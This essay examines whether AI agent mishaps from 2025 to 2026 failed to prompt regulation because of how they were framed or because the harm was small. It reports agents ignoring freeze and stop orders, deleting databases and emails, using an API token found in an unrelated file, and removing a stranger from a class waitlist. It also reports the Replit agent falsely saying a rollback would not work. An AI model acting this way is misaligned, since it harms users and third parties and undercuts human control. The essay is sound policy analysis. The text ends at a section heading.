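# Could small AI agent mishaps have led to regulation if they had been described differently?

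## Two explanations for why no regulation followed

In July 2025 an AI coding tool from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a network for software businesses, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data and that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with a list of new safeguards. Between 2023 and mid-2026 similar tools deleted other databases, emptied inboxes and disrupted small firms, and their developers mostly responded with apologies and fixes, as Replit did. No new law followed. Different descriptions of these events might have led to a law or a milder government reaction, or the events may have been too small for any description to matter.

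### Agents, mishaps and frames

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or filling in forms, rather than only answering in text. An agent mishap is an unintended action by an agent, in real use or in testing, that harms or intrudes on someone without causing death, injury or large public damage.

Officials and researchers have not agreed on a word for such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ most over harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to actual harm, though harm to property is enough. Its incident monitor includes the Replit deletion as *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes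 Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and lists economic harm to a business. The European Union's AI Act is much stricter. It defines a "serious incident" as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

A frame is a description of an event that can define the problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). Masad's public post about the deletion, as NDTV reproduced it, does nearly all of this. The problem was an agent that deleted production data, and the judgement was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The remedy was an automatic separation between test and live databases, plus a refund and a post-mortem, which implies that the cause was a missing barrier. This is the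 fixable-bug frame, which describes a mishap as an ordinary software fault that the developer has repaired or will repair. The same facts would support a rival frame, in which an agent acted against explicit instructions and nobody outside the company will check whether the repair works.

### A scale of policy reactions

"No regulation" is vague until one says what might have happened instead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that an analyst can explain an outcome only after naming the alternatives to it (Fearon (1991), *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*). For agent mishaps, the alternatives form a scale with five levels.

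1. An authority issues an advisory, a public warning or guidance that binds nobody.
2. An authority opens an inquiry or enforces a law that already exists. Only a standing regulator can do this, meaning one that already has legal power over the product or sector when the incident happens.
3. A legislature or an agency makes a new binding rule.
4. Governments begin international talks about the problem.
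5. Governments conclude a treaty and so bind themselves.

One office with a few staff can write an advisory without proof of damage. A new statute needs a majority and a place on a crowded agenda, and a treaty needs agreement among governments whose interests conflict. So a mishap might well be enough for an advisory but have no real chance of leading to a treaty, and the two explanations below could each be right about different levels of regulation.

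*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents recorded up to December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies. The most common response was a statement from whoever had caused the harm, in 541 cases (51%). Regulators and government bodies led investigations in 220 cases and imposed penalties in 101. Laws or policies changed in 79 cases, but regulators or governments led only 54 of those changes, about 5% of all incidents. The rest include private changes, such as a company revising its privacy policy. These counts are approximate because a language model did the classification, and it matched human coders 87% of the time on what happened and 79% on who did it. The true rate of official reactions is probably lower, because the repository relies mainly on news reports and other public sources, which favour prominent cases.

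### The framing explanation

According to the framing explanation, the fixable-bug frame prevented a policy reaction that another frame would have produced. Spelled out, the argument runs:

- Some authority could have reacted to the mishaps. It had the power to do so and was not already set against using it.
- The fixable-bug frame dominated what officials and the public read about them.
- That frame removed the reason to act, because a fault that its maker is already repairing leaves an authority with nothing to do.
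- A rival frame, true to the same facts, would have supplied a reason.
- Therefore, under the rival frame, an authority would have reacted.

One can fairly easily check whether the frame dominated by reading the statements and the coverage, but this does little to show that it influenced officials. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced the audience. An official who read Masad's post may have ignored the deletion for unrelated reasons.

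The opening premise may also not hold for part of the period. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a "regulatory winter" in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to curb federal and state AI rules and the EU moved to amend its own AI Act. If governments were determined to make fewer rules whatever happened, neither the frames nor the size of the harms explains why no new binding rule appeared that year. This objection is weaker for milder responses, since an agency can publish a warning or open a case under existing law while its government is deregulating.

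### The low-harm explanation

The low-harm explanation has a simpler structure:

- Officials act only when harm passes some level.
- The harms from agent mishaps lay below that level.
- The level concerns the harm itself, so no description can carry an event across it.
- Therefore no frame would have produced a reaction.

Recent AI laws give the opening premise some support. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the events on its list involve death, bodily injury or catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same list. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators who set such criteria were evidently not thinking of incidents as small as a deleted customer list. But the criteria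 determine when developers must report an incident, so they are weak evidence of how much harm it takes before an agency issues a warning or a legislature passes another law.

The premise is also not strictly true, because officials sometimes act before any harm has occurred. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Bracy reports that President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of advanced AI systems in the weeks after Anthropic, an AI developer, revealed that its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. In that case, a capability alarmed governments. At the conference Bracy was covering, Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI executive, said of past shocks that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and named timing, public pressure and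 media reaction as the other factors.

Regulation probably depends on the level of actual or expected harm, and the two explanations conflict over expected harm. A deleted database does the same damage however it is described, but the description can change how much harm people expect next, because it can change what they think the deletion is a symptom of. Someone who sees a missing barrier between two databases expects no repeat once the barrier is up, whereas someone who sees an agent that disregards orders expects the same behaviour wherever people deploy such agents. A defender of the low-harm explanation has to argue that the second account would not have concerned officials either.

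### Private, reversible and cheap

"Low harm" combines three properties. The losses were private, because they fell mostly on the person or firm that had chosen to run the agent. They were reversible, because someone could restore the data or resend the messages. And they cost little. The typical mishap has all three properties, so we cannot tell from typical mishaps which of them kept officials away. Fearon calls this habit the "loading up of explanatory factors". A researcher lists several causes that were all present wherever the outcome occurred, and then cannot say whether one of them produced the outcome alone while the others were irrelevant.

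The low-harm explanation has different versions, depending on whether it mattered most that the losses were private, cheap or reversible. Telling them apart takes cases in which one property is missing. If an agent enters a government website without permission and damages nothing, the harm is cheap and reversible but not private. If it wipes the only copy of a family's photographs, the loss is private and cheap but permanent. If it causes a day-long outage at a large company and every record is restored afterwards, the loss is private and reversible but may cost millions. If it mattered most that the losses were private, a trivial intrusion on a public body could set off a reaction that an expensive accident inside a company would not.

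Officials also can't take reversibility into account unless people report it. The OECD's entry on Replit, which is machine-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view, refers to permanent data loss, while Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered his data. An official who relied on the entry would have thought the event was worse than it was.

### Why silence cannot decide between them

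Under either explanation, we would expect no reaction to a small private mishap described as a fixable bug. Most of the recorded cases up to mid-2026 are of this kind, so a hundred more like them would not favour one explanation over the other.

The lack of regulation may not need a special explanation. If each mishap had the same chance of prompting a government-led change in law or policy as the average incident that Xiao and colleagues examined, about 5%, then twenty unrelated mishaps would all pass without such a change roughly 35% of the time (0.949 to the power of 20). This assumption is crude, and I would guess that 5% is too high, since the repository includes deepfake abuse and unlawful facial recognition, which injure identifiable members of the public. A lower rate would make the lack of regulation even less surprising.

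The informative cases are those in which the frame and the size of the harm come apart.

| Kind of case | If the framing explanation is right | If the low-harm explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Small private harm, fixable-bug frame | No reaction | No reaction |
| Small private harm, rival frame | Reaction | No reaction |
| Small harm to public victims, fixable-bug frame | No reaction | No reaction, unless the private character of the losses was what kept officials away |
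| Large harm, fixable-bug frame | Little or no reaction | Reaction |

A case that predates AI agents suggests how a small harm can play out under a rival frame. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and the site's automatic cropping kept McConnell both times. Other users repeated the test, and the story spread as one about racism. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, recounts how Twitter then gave up the algorithm and conceded that it had been wrong to use any algorithm for the task. The rival frame thus led the company to do more than patch the algorithm. No regulator appears in the account, which fits the low-harm explanation, but Shaffer Shane was writing about how the public can change AI systems and had little reason to look for one.

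### How to test a claim about what would have happened

Both explanations make claims about what would have happened if people had described the same mishaps differently. Fearon argues that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to test such a claim. One is to find actual cases that resemble the original except in the supposed cause, and see whether the outcome also differs. The other is to imagine the original case without that cause and argue about what would have followed, using the historical facts and independently supported general principles.

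Comparing actual cases can mislead because the cases may differ in other ways that also affect the outcome. People are probably more likely to call a mishap a loss of control when it did more harm, so mishaps described that way will tend to be more harmful. A researcher could then mistake an effect of the harm for an effect of the description. A fair comparison has to use mishaps that did roughly the same amount of harm.

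The imagined case needs a stated mechanism. Fearon's example is the theory that the First World War was caused in part by a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that whoever struck first would gain a great advantage. Stephen Van Evera defended the theory by arguing that if rational statesmen had believed defenders had the advantage, a crisis like that of July 1914 would have been much less likely to escalate. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to other wars. Sagan's objection concerns what Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability, the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with all the other facts the argument relies on.

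Whether a thought experiment about an agent mishap meets the cotenability condition depends on whether the new description would have required other facts to change. A newspaper or a senator could have used the rival frame with the data still restored and the refund still paid. Masad would never have called his own product uncontrollable, but on Fearon's account a supposition can be useful even if it could not have come true. A thought experiment that needs hospital records in the database before anyone takes notice changes the harm as well as the frame, so it no longer tests the frame alone. Fearon advises changing as little as possible.

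He adds that saying which of two causes mattered more takes two cases, imagined or actual, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. Ranking low harm above framing therefore requires both a small harm under a rival frame and a large harm under the fixable-bug frame, which are two of the rows in the table.

Some scholars distrust counterfactual questions like this one as speculation. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, is more wary of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support what they already believe, and he asks analysts to test each counterfactual against its competitors. He also asks them to consider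 whether the people involved would have steered events back to their original course. Developers can do this by announcing a fix the day after an alarming headline, and a different description of the mishap would have to remain convincing after that announcement to persuade anyone.

Levy also recommends short-term predictions, which favours the lower rungs of the scale. We can argue from a regulator's usual behaviour about whether it would have opened an inquiry within a few months of a mishap. A treaty several years later would depend on so many intervening decisions that almost any story about it could sound plausible.

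## What the mishaps cost and how they were described

Four agent mishaps became widely known between July 2025 and April 2026. First, Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. Amazon's cloud business then had a 13-hour interruption, a Meta researcher's email was deleted in bulk, and finally a database that car-rental firms depended on was erased. None of these harms resembles the deaths and injuries that make up most of SB 53's reporting list. The losses differed in who bore them and how long they lasted. The companies and victims also gave quite different accounts of what had gone wrong, and the fixable-bug frame was only one of them.

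### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. Fortune reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during the freeze Lemkin had ordered. When he questioned it, the agent generated a statement that it had run commands without permission, had panicked when its queries came back empty and had "destroyed months of work in seconds". It also generated a claim that the rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work in his case. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

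The agent's wrong answer about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because an owner who believed it would have had no reason to try one. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the answer if he had known then what he had since learned. Fortune gave no figure for the loss and reported no harm to the executives and companies in the records. The only known victim was Lemkin, who had chosen to run the agent as an experiment.

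Besides a barrier between test and live databases, Masad announced a better rollback system and a "planning/chat-only mode", in which users can work out a change with the AI without putting their code at risk. He offered the planning mode in response to Lemkin's complaint about the freeze, but it does not make the agent obey an order to stop once the user has let it act.

In a post on X, Lemkin came close to the rival description, that of an agent that disregards orders. He asked how anybody could use the tool on live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". But in the same post he granted that Replit was a tool "with flaws like every tool". By the time Fortune interviewed him, he had largely accepted Masad's description of the event, and he spoke of "good, important steps on a journey".

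### Amazon, December 2025

The disruption at Amazon happened in mid-December 2025 and became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to their account, as summarised by GeekWire, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", since engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

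Amazon replied with a public post that gave a different cause and described a smaller event. The company attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Decoder reported that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

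Despite their different tones, the two accounts agree that someone had set up access that was too broad and that an agent with that access chose a drastic repair. If either had not happened, the service would have stayed up. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same access. But the important question in the dispute is how often a person would have done it, and on this Amazon said only that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, a statement The Decoder also reported. Amazon sells agents of this kind to its customers, as GeekWire pointed out, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve AI.

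Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon therefore disputed only which part of the company had been disrupted.

Amazon's description differs slightly from the fixable-bug frame because it blames whoever set the permissions, which implies that the agent needs no repair. Amazon still announced a remedy, requiring engineers to get a colleague's review before they can access live systems. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), instead treats the tool's autonomous actions as central and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". But the Financial Times' sources had said that engineers let the agent make the changes, and Amazon had said that access was too loose. Anyone who relied on the entry would have wrongly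 believed that the agent acted without permission.

### OpenClaw, February 2026

Summer Yue is a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent advertised on its website as able to clear inboxes, send messages and manage calendars (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved.

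A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails* (2026), the text of Yue's mailbox exceeded that limit, and the software compressed the earlier part of the exchange to make room, which removed her instruction. The agent then deleted messages from before 15 February that were not on a list of mail to keep. Yue used her phone to send it several orders to stop, but they had no effect. She finally ran to the computer it was working on, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended the process.

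The accounts of her loss differ. TMTPost reports more than 200 deleted emails and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds", while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists only an attempt to delete them. TMTPost calls the damage irreversible but does not mention whether Yue looked for the emails in a trash folder or a backup. Again, the person who lost the mail had installed the agent herself, and TMTPost mentions no loss to anyone else.

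Yue blamed herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounted that when an X user asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits on purpose or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she had grown overconfident because the same method had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, and added, "Real inboxes hit different." She also joked that alignment researchers "aren't immune to misalignment".

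Overconfidence, Yue's own explanation, accounts for why she let the agent loose on a large mailbox, but not for why her orders to stop had no effect. That was a property of the product and would have been the same for a more cautious user. TMTPost made this argument in general terms, tracing the risk to product design across the industry rather than to the victims' errors. The press and the monitors were also less forgiving than Yue. The OECD monitor itself chose the word "rogue" for its title, and Fortune treated a Meta director's trouble as a reason to worry about everyone else. In this case the victim gave the mild description and observers gave the alarming one, the reverse of what one would expect if companies had imposed the mild description on everybody.

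### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its live database in nine seconds. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a day later in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, an AI coding tool, was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. The agent met a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an API token (a digital key that lets one program give orders to another) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's firm had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that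 it also allowed deletions.

Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted with the database. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms that used Crane's software had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and he expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks. Many of the rental firms were small businesses, some of which, he wrote, "literally cannot operate" without the software. The PocketOS incident was therefore only loosely "private". No public body suffered, but the loss reached the rental firms and their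 customers, who had not chosen to run the agent.

The length of the loss depends on whether one counts the outage or the missing data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives an outage of 30 hours, probably because Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had loaded the old backup and his customers were working again, with gaps. Railway had recovered the missing three months of data by 27 April, when Crane announced it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. The OECD's entry has the same date but lists significant data loss, so the monitor overstated how permanent the damage was, as it had with Replit.

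Nobody published a total cost. It would have included a weekend of emergency work at PocketOS and at every rental firm that used it, plus any bookings those firms lost. Crane also contacted lawyers.

#### What Crane blamed

Crane's post contains the strongest criticism in any of the four cases. The phrase "systemic failures", which headlines and summaries picked up, refers to two companies, Cursor and Railway. Elsewhere he widened the charge to "an entire industry" that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards. Near the end he narrowed it again, asking readers to see the event as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. Anthropic made the model, and he left its share of the responsibility for a later article.

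Crane also tried to prevent the event from being described as a one-off by listing earlier complaints about Cursor, including a deletion that cost $57,000 and a user who lost a dissertation. He wrote that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged "a critical bug" after an agent kept executing commands even though the user had typed an order to run nothing. Crane used that admission as evidence of a pattern. Describing mishaps as fixable bugs can become less convincing with repetition, because critics can collect the explanations and argue that the fixes are not working.

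Crane's remedies were much narrower than his accusation. He wanted destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give, and keys to work only for their intended purpose. He also wanted backups stored apart from the data they protect, and hosting companies to publish how quickly they can recover lost data. He argued that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard, so the systems that receive an agent's commands must enforce the limits. These are all demands on vendors. A legislature could make any of them a legal requirement, but Crane did not ask for that, and his post does not appeal to a regulator. He appealed to other founders, engineers and reporters.

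#### What Railway answered

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered Crane's first alarm with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", almost the same words Masad had used nine months earlier. Mahmoud Abdelwahab then gave the company's full account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used an older route that carried them out immediately. Railway extended the delay to that route and to the backups. The old route had only made the backups look unavailable, and the company already had separate off-site copies. Abdelwahab concluded that "this issue can't happen moving forward".

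Railway and Crane disagreed about the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens all had the same unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token steered users towards more access than they needed.

Abdelwahab's article contains both frames. Midway through, he wrote that agents in general work from an interpretation of a task, that this interpretation can drift, and that after a mistake agents tend to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. An official could have read that passage as a reason for concern about every company that hosts data. Abdelwahab then assured readers that none of this was "a knock on agents" and described Railway's own products for agents.

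The companies that made the agent contributed almost nothing to the public description. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was restored, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* noted that Anthropic had not yet answered its request for comment. The fix came from Railway, which hosted the data. It blocks one way of losing a database there but doesn't change the agent, which had gone looking for a key.

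Crane's tone changed once his data was recovered. When he announced the recovery, he thanked God, proposed that he and Railway work together on better tools, and said he had always loved the service. Levy asks analysts to look for this kind of return to the original course in a counterfactual. A senator who had taken up Crane's post on Saturday would by Monday have been left with a victim who had his data back and a host that had changed its system. Crane's complaint about the industry would still have been true, but he had largely moved on from it.

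### A wiped drive and a place in a gym class

Three of the four losses were reversible, and nobody has established whether Yue's was. A loss in January 2026 was permanent, according to TMTPost. The Chinese developer Qu Jiangfeng asked Antigravity, a coding agent from Google, to delete some unneeded program files. The agent failed to allow for a space in a folder name, so Windows interpreted its command as an instruction to wipe the whole drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and Qu lost years of source code and notes.

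This mishap best fits the words "software fault". Three separate tests reproduced the failure every time a folder name contained a space, and a programmer could correct it like any other bug. Yet it did the most lasting damage of any case here. Fixing a fault does not necessarily reverse the harm, but calling a mishap a fixable bug tends to obscure this, because readers who learn that the maker has repaired the product may assume that the loss has been undone too.

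At a gym in Australia, by contrast, an agent's action benefited its user and harmed a stranger. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that a member's OpenClaw agent, apparently without the member's knowledge, removed another person from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later produced an apology but could not restore the other person's position. The harm was trivial, and the user had less reason to complain than Lemkin or Crane. Mishaps of this kind may be more common than the record suggests, because the person who can see what the agent did benefits from it, and the person who loses out may never learn that an agent was involved.

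### The cases side by side

| Case | Who lost | Reversible? | Cost | Harm to third parties | Main descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Private: one entrepreneur | Yes | No figure | None reported | Product fault, now repaired (Masad, later largely Lemkin) |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Private: Amazon | Yes, after 13 hours | No figure | Users of one cost-tracking service in one region | User error (Amazon); outage caused by AI (press) |
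| Antigravity, January 2026 | Private: one developer | No | No figure; years of work | None reported | Design flaw common to the industry (TMTPost) |
| OpenClaw and email, February 2026 | Private: one researcher | Unclear | No figure | None reported | User error (Yue); rogue agent (press and OECD) |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Private: one small firm | Yes, in about three days | No total | Rental firms and their customers | Failure of two vendors and an industry (Crane); gap now closed (Railway) |
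| OpenClaw and the gym, mid-2026 | Private: one gym member | No | Trivial | The loser was the third party | Loss of control (researchers) |

The cost column is nearly empty. The only sum attached to any mishap in this group is the $57,000 that Crane cited for an earlier deletion. This matters for the low-harm explanation, because the guess that losses were small, though reasonable since no business closed, rests on the absence of published figures. An agency weighing these mishaps against its other work would have had no other figure to use. Small firms have little reason to publish their losses, and Amazon had a strong incentive to describe its event as minor.

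No case in the table has a public victim either, so comparing the cases cannot show whether an intrusion on a government or an outside institution would have mattered more. Such an intrusion might have mattered more in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. The cases do differ in the permanence of the damage and in harm to third parties. PocketOS is the most informative case because the harm reached outsiders and the victim, who wrote well and wanted attention, described it in hostile terms.

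The framing explanation holds only if most of what people read described the mishaps as fixable bugs. That is reasonably true for Replit, but not for Amazon, which denied that the AI tool had a fault to fix. Press coverage of Yue and PocketOS was more dramatic. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, lists a Tom's Hardware headline in which the coding tool "goes rogue" and a PC Gamer headline that begins "Here we go again".

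A defender of the framing explanation could widen the frame to include user error. Amazon's misconfigured access, Yue's rookie mistake and Railway's outdated route all confine the cause to one setting that somebody has corrected or should have set up differently, which leaves little for an authority to do. This is a fair amendment and covers nearly everything the companies said, but it does not cover the headlines. It also makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any specific account of a cause would then count as a frame that suppressed regulation.

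The alarming headlines were also flawed, because they relied on the agents' confessions. Fortune put the Replit agent's apology in its headline, and Live Science did the same with the PocketOS agent's admission that it had violated every principle. Crane treated the admission as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing". Live Science cautioned that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, and may apologise because an angry user seems to want an apology. A confession is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted, although logs of its commands would show that it did act. Readers who knew this could dismiss the whole story as theatre, while others were left with the impression of a guilty machine. Neither reaction would help an official decide what to require of a company.

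The descriptions also rarely proposed a public remedy, which is the part of a frame that would matter most to an authority. Lemkin wanted a product he could trust, Crane wanted better engineering from vendors, and TMTPost called for security standards for agents, but set by the industry. No law followed these cases, which counts against the view that alarm alone would have been enough. It is weaker evidence on whether joining the alarm to a specific legal demand would have worked, because hardly any of the accounts did that. The PocketOS incident also happened only weeks before the middle of 2026, too recently for a legislature to have responded.

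The OECD's monitor has an entry on each of the four main cases. But software generates these entries, so they mean less than an advisory, which an official has to decide to issue. Authorities in China did restrict the use of OpenClaw.

### How many other incidents there were

The main public counts of such events measure different things, and none measures the cost of mishaps. The AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI incident, had reached number 1697 by 21 September 2026. Its newest entry was about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The PocketOS deletion is number 1469, so the database added over 200 numbers in the five months after it, but most of those may not involve agents.

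The archive also gives a rough idea of how much notice each event attracted. It lists three press reports on PocketOS, one on Yue's email, and 29 on a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017. These figures depend on what people submit and miss much of the coverage, including Live Science's, so they are a poor guide to how many people heard about each case. They suggest, though, that the archive's contributors did not treat the deletion of a company's data as a landmark.

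METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, keeps a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

All 24 public cases come from the developers' own publications, 21 from reports that Anthropic issued with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None of the four main cases can be among them, because those became known through victims and the press. Outsiders therefore learn about agent mishaps from two sources that hardly overlap. Victims publicise harm that they can see and are angry about, while developers report conduct that they found in their own systems, often with no outside victim. METR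 adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The largest count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, with UK government backing. The observatory collects posts on X in which people report that an AI system appeared to evade human control or pursue a goal its user did not intend. Eastern Eye reported that it had counted more than 1,600 such incidents in 2026 so far, including over 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June.

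If July had a little over 300 incidents and June about 160, and the total runs to the end of July, then January to May averaged well over 200 a month. June was therefore a low month, and part of July's increase was a return to the earlier level. The total is still large for a project that began only in November 2025.

The count probably understates the true number, as the observatory points out. An incident is counted only if somebody notices what the agent did, thinks it worth mentioning and posts about it on one social network. Most of the people who did so this year were software developers using AI at work, so the count will miss most of what happens to people who would not recognise an agent's mistake. A post also gives only the user's side of the story, which may lead to overcounting. The observatory requires clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, but it cannot inspect the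 user's computer.

Most of the recorded incidents did no significant harm, which fits the low-harm explanation. The observatory also rated a growing share of them as more severe, but because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved, not the damage done. Someone who knows of more than 1,600 reports in seven or eight months has grounds to expect further harm, whatever Replit did to its databases, while someone who has heard only about Lemkin knows of one deletion and one repair. But the observatory had not yet begun its count when Replit was in the news.

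Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the account of Twitter's cropping algorithm, is now a senior policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Eastern Eye, he said people sometimes believe misaligned behaviour happens only in tests. The observatory's researchers called for government action that Crane's post did not mention. In their view, AI companies should be obliged to watch for serious losses of control and tell the authorities about them, and a government should be able to limit an AI service for a time in a severe case.

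## How a description can stop a policy reaction, and whether this one did

The observatory's researchers wanted new government powers, while Lemkin and Crane wanted better software. All were responding to agents that had done things nobody asked for, so the events alone do not explain the difference. Political scientists have long argued that what people demand after a harm depends on what they believe caused it.

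### Causal stories

Deborah Stone gave this argument its best-known form in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a paper in Political Science Quarterly (1989). A causal story is an account of who or what brought a harm about. Stone sorts these stories by whether somebody directed the action and whether somebody wanted the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook section that uses the 2002 version of her scheme, lists four kinds of cause, and each points towards a different remedy:

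- An accidental cause is fate or luck, as in a flood. Nobody is at fault, so the usual response is relief or insurance.
- An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm. The textbook's examples include companies that put profit ahead of pollution control. The response is punishment or a ban.
- A mechanical cause is something without a will of its own, such as a machine, that carries out what somebody designed it to do. The response is to change the machine or pursue whoever set it up.
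- An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with a result that nobody wanted, whether through ignorance or carelessness. Negligence belongs here, and the response is warnings, safety standards or liability.

Because the remedy depends on the story told about an event, people who might have to pay for that remedy have a reason to promote a different story. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) draw on Stone to note that officials can shift the blame from human failings to chance by calling an event unforeseeable.

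### How the fixable-bug frame removes the reason to act

When Masad said the deletion of Lemkin's database should never have been possible, he was not describing an accident. Replit had deliberately built a product, and the product did harm that nobody wanted, which is an inadvertent cause. Stories of this kind normally invite standards and liability, so an admission like Masad's ought to encourage regulation. It doesn't, because the fixable-bug frame adds three claims to the admission:

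1. The company has found the cause. Officials open inquiries mostly to learn what happened, so an inquiry would have little to add.
2. The company is competent to deal with the fault, since it knows its product better than any agency does and wants to keep its customers. An outside supervisor would not improve matters.
3. The company has made the repair. A new rule would therefore forbid something that can no longer happen.

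Only the past harm is left, and a refund can settle that. The company has admitted to something close to negligence, but an official who accepts all three claims has no more to do than if the harm had been bad luck.

All three claims rest on the company's word, and an official who doubts any of them once again has a reason to act. In the Replit case, the weakest claim is that the company found the cause. A missing barrier explains how the agent could reach the live database, but not why it kept working after Lemkin had ordered a freeze. The claimed repair covers only one vendor, so it gives no assurance about rival companies' agents. A critic can therefore challenge the company's diagnosis by asking a question it leaves open, without offering a complete alternative.

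Headlines about rogue agents can leave an official in much the same position as the fixable-bug frame does, though the two seem to contradict each other. If the agent is to blame, no person directed or wanted the deletion, which is nearly Stone's definition of an accident. A regulator cannot fine an agent, so the headline would need to add a claim about people, for example that a company sold a tool it knew could ignore orders. Crane made such a claim when he collected earlier complaints about Cursor, but most of the headlines blamed only the agent.

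This helps the framing explanation, because alarming coverage may not have been a true rival to the fixable-bug frame. But the problem would then be that almost nobody, friendly or hostile, named a person or firm whose conduct an authority could regulate, rather than that companies made the mishaps sound harmless.

### Contests need two sides

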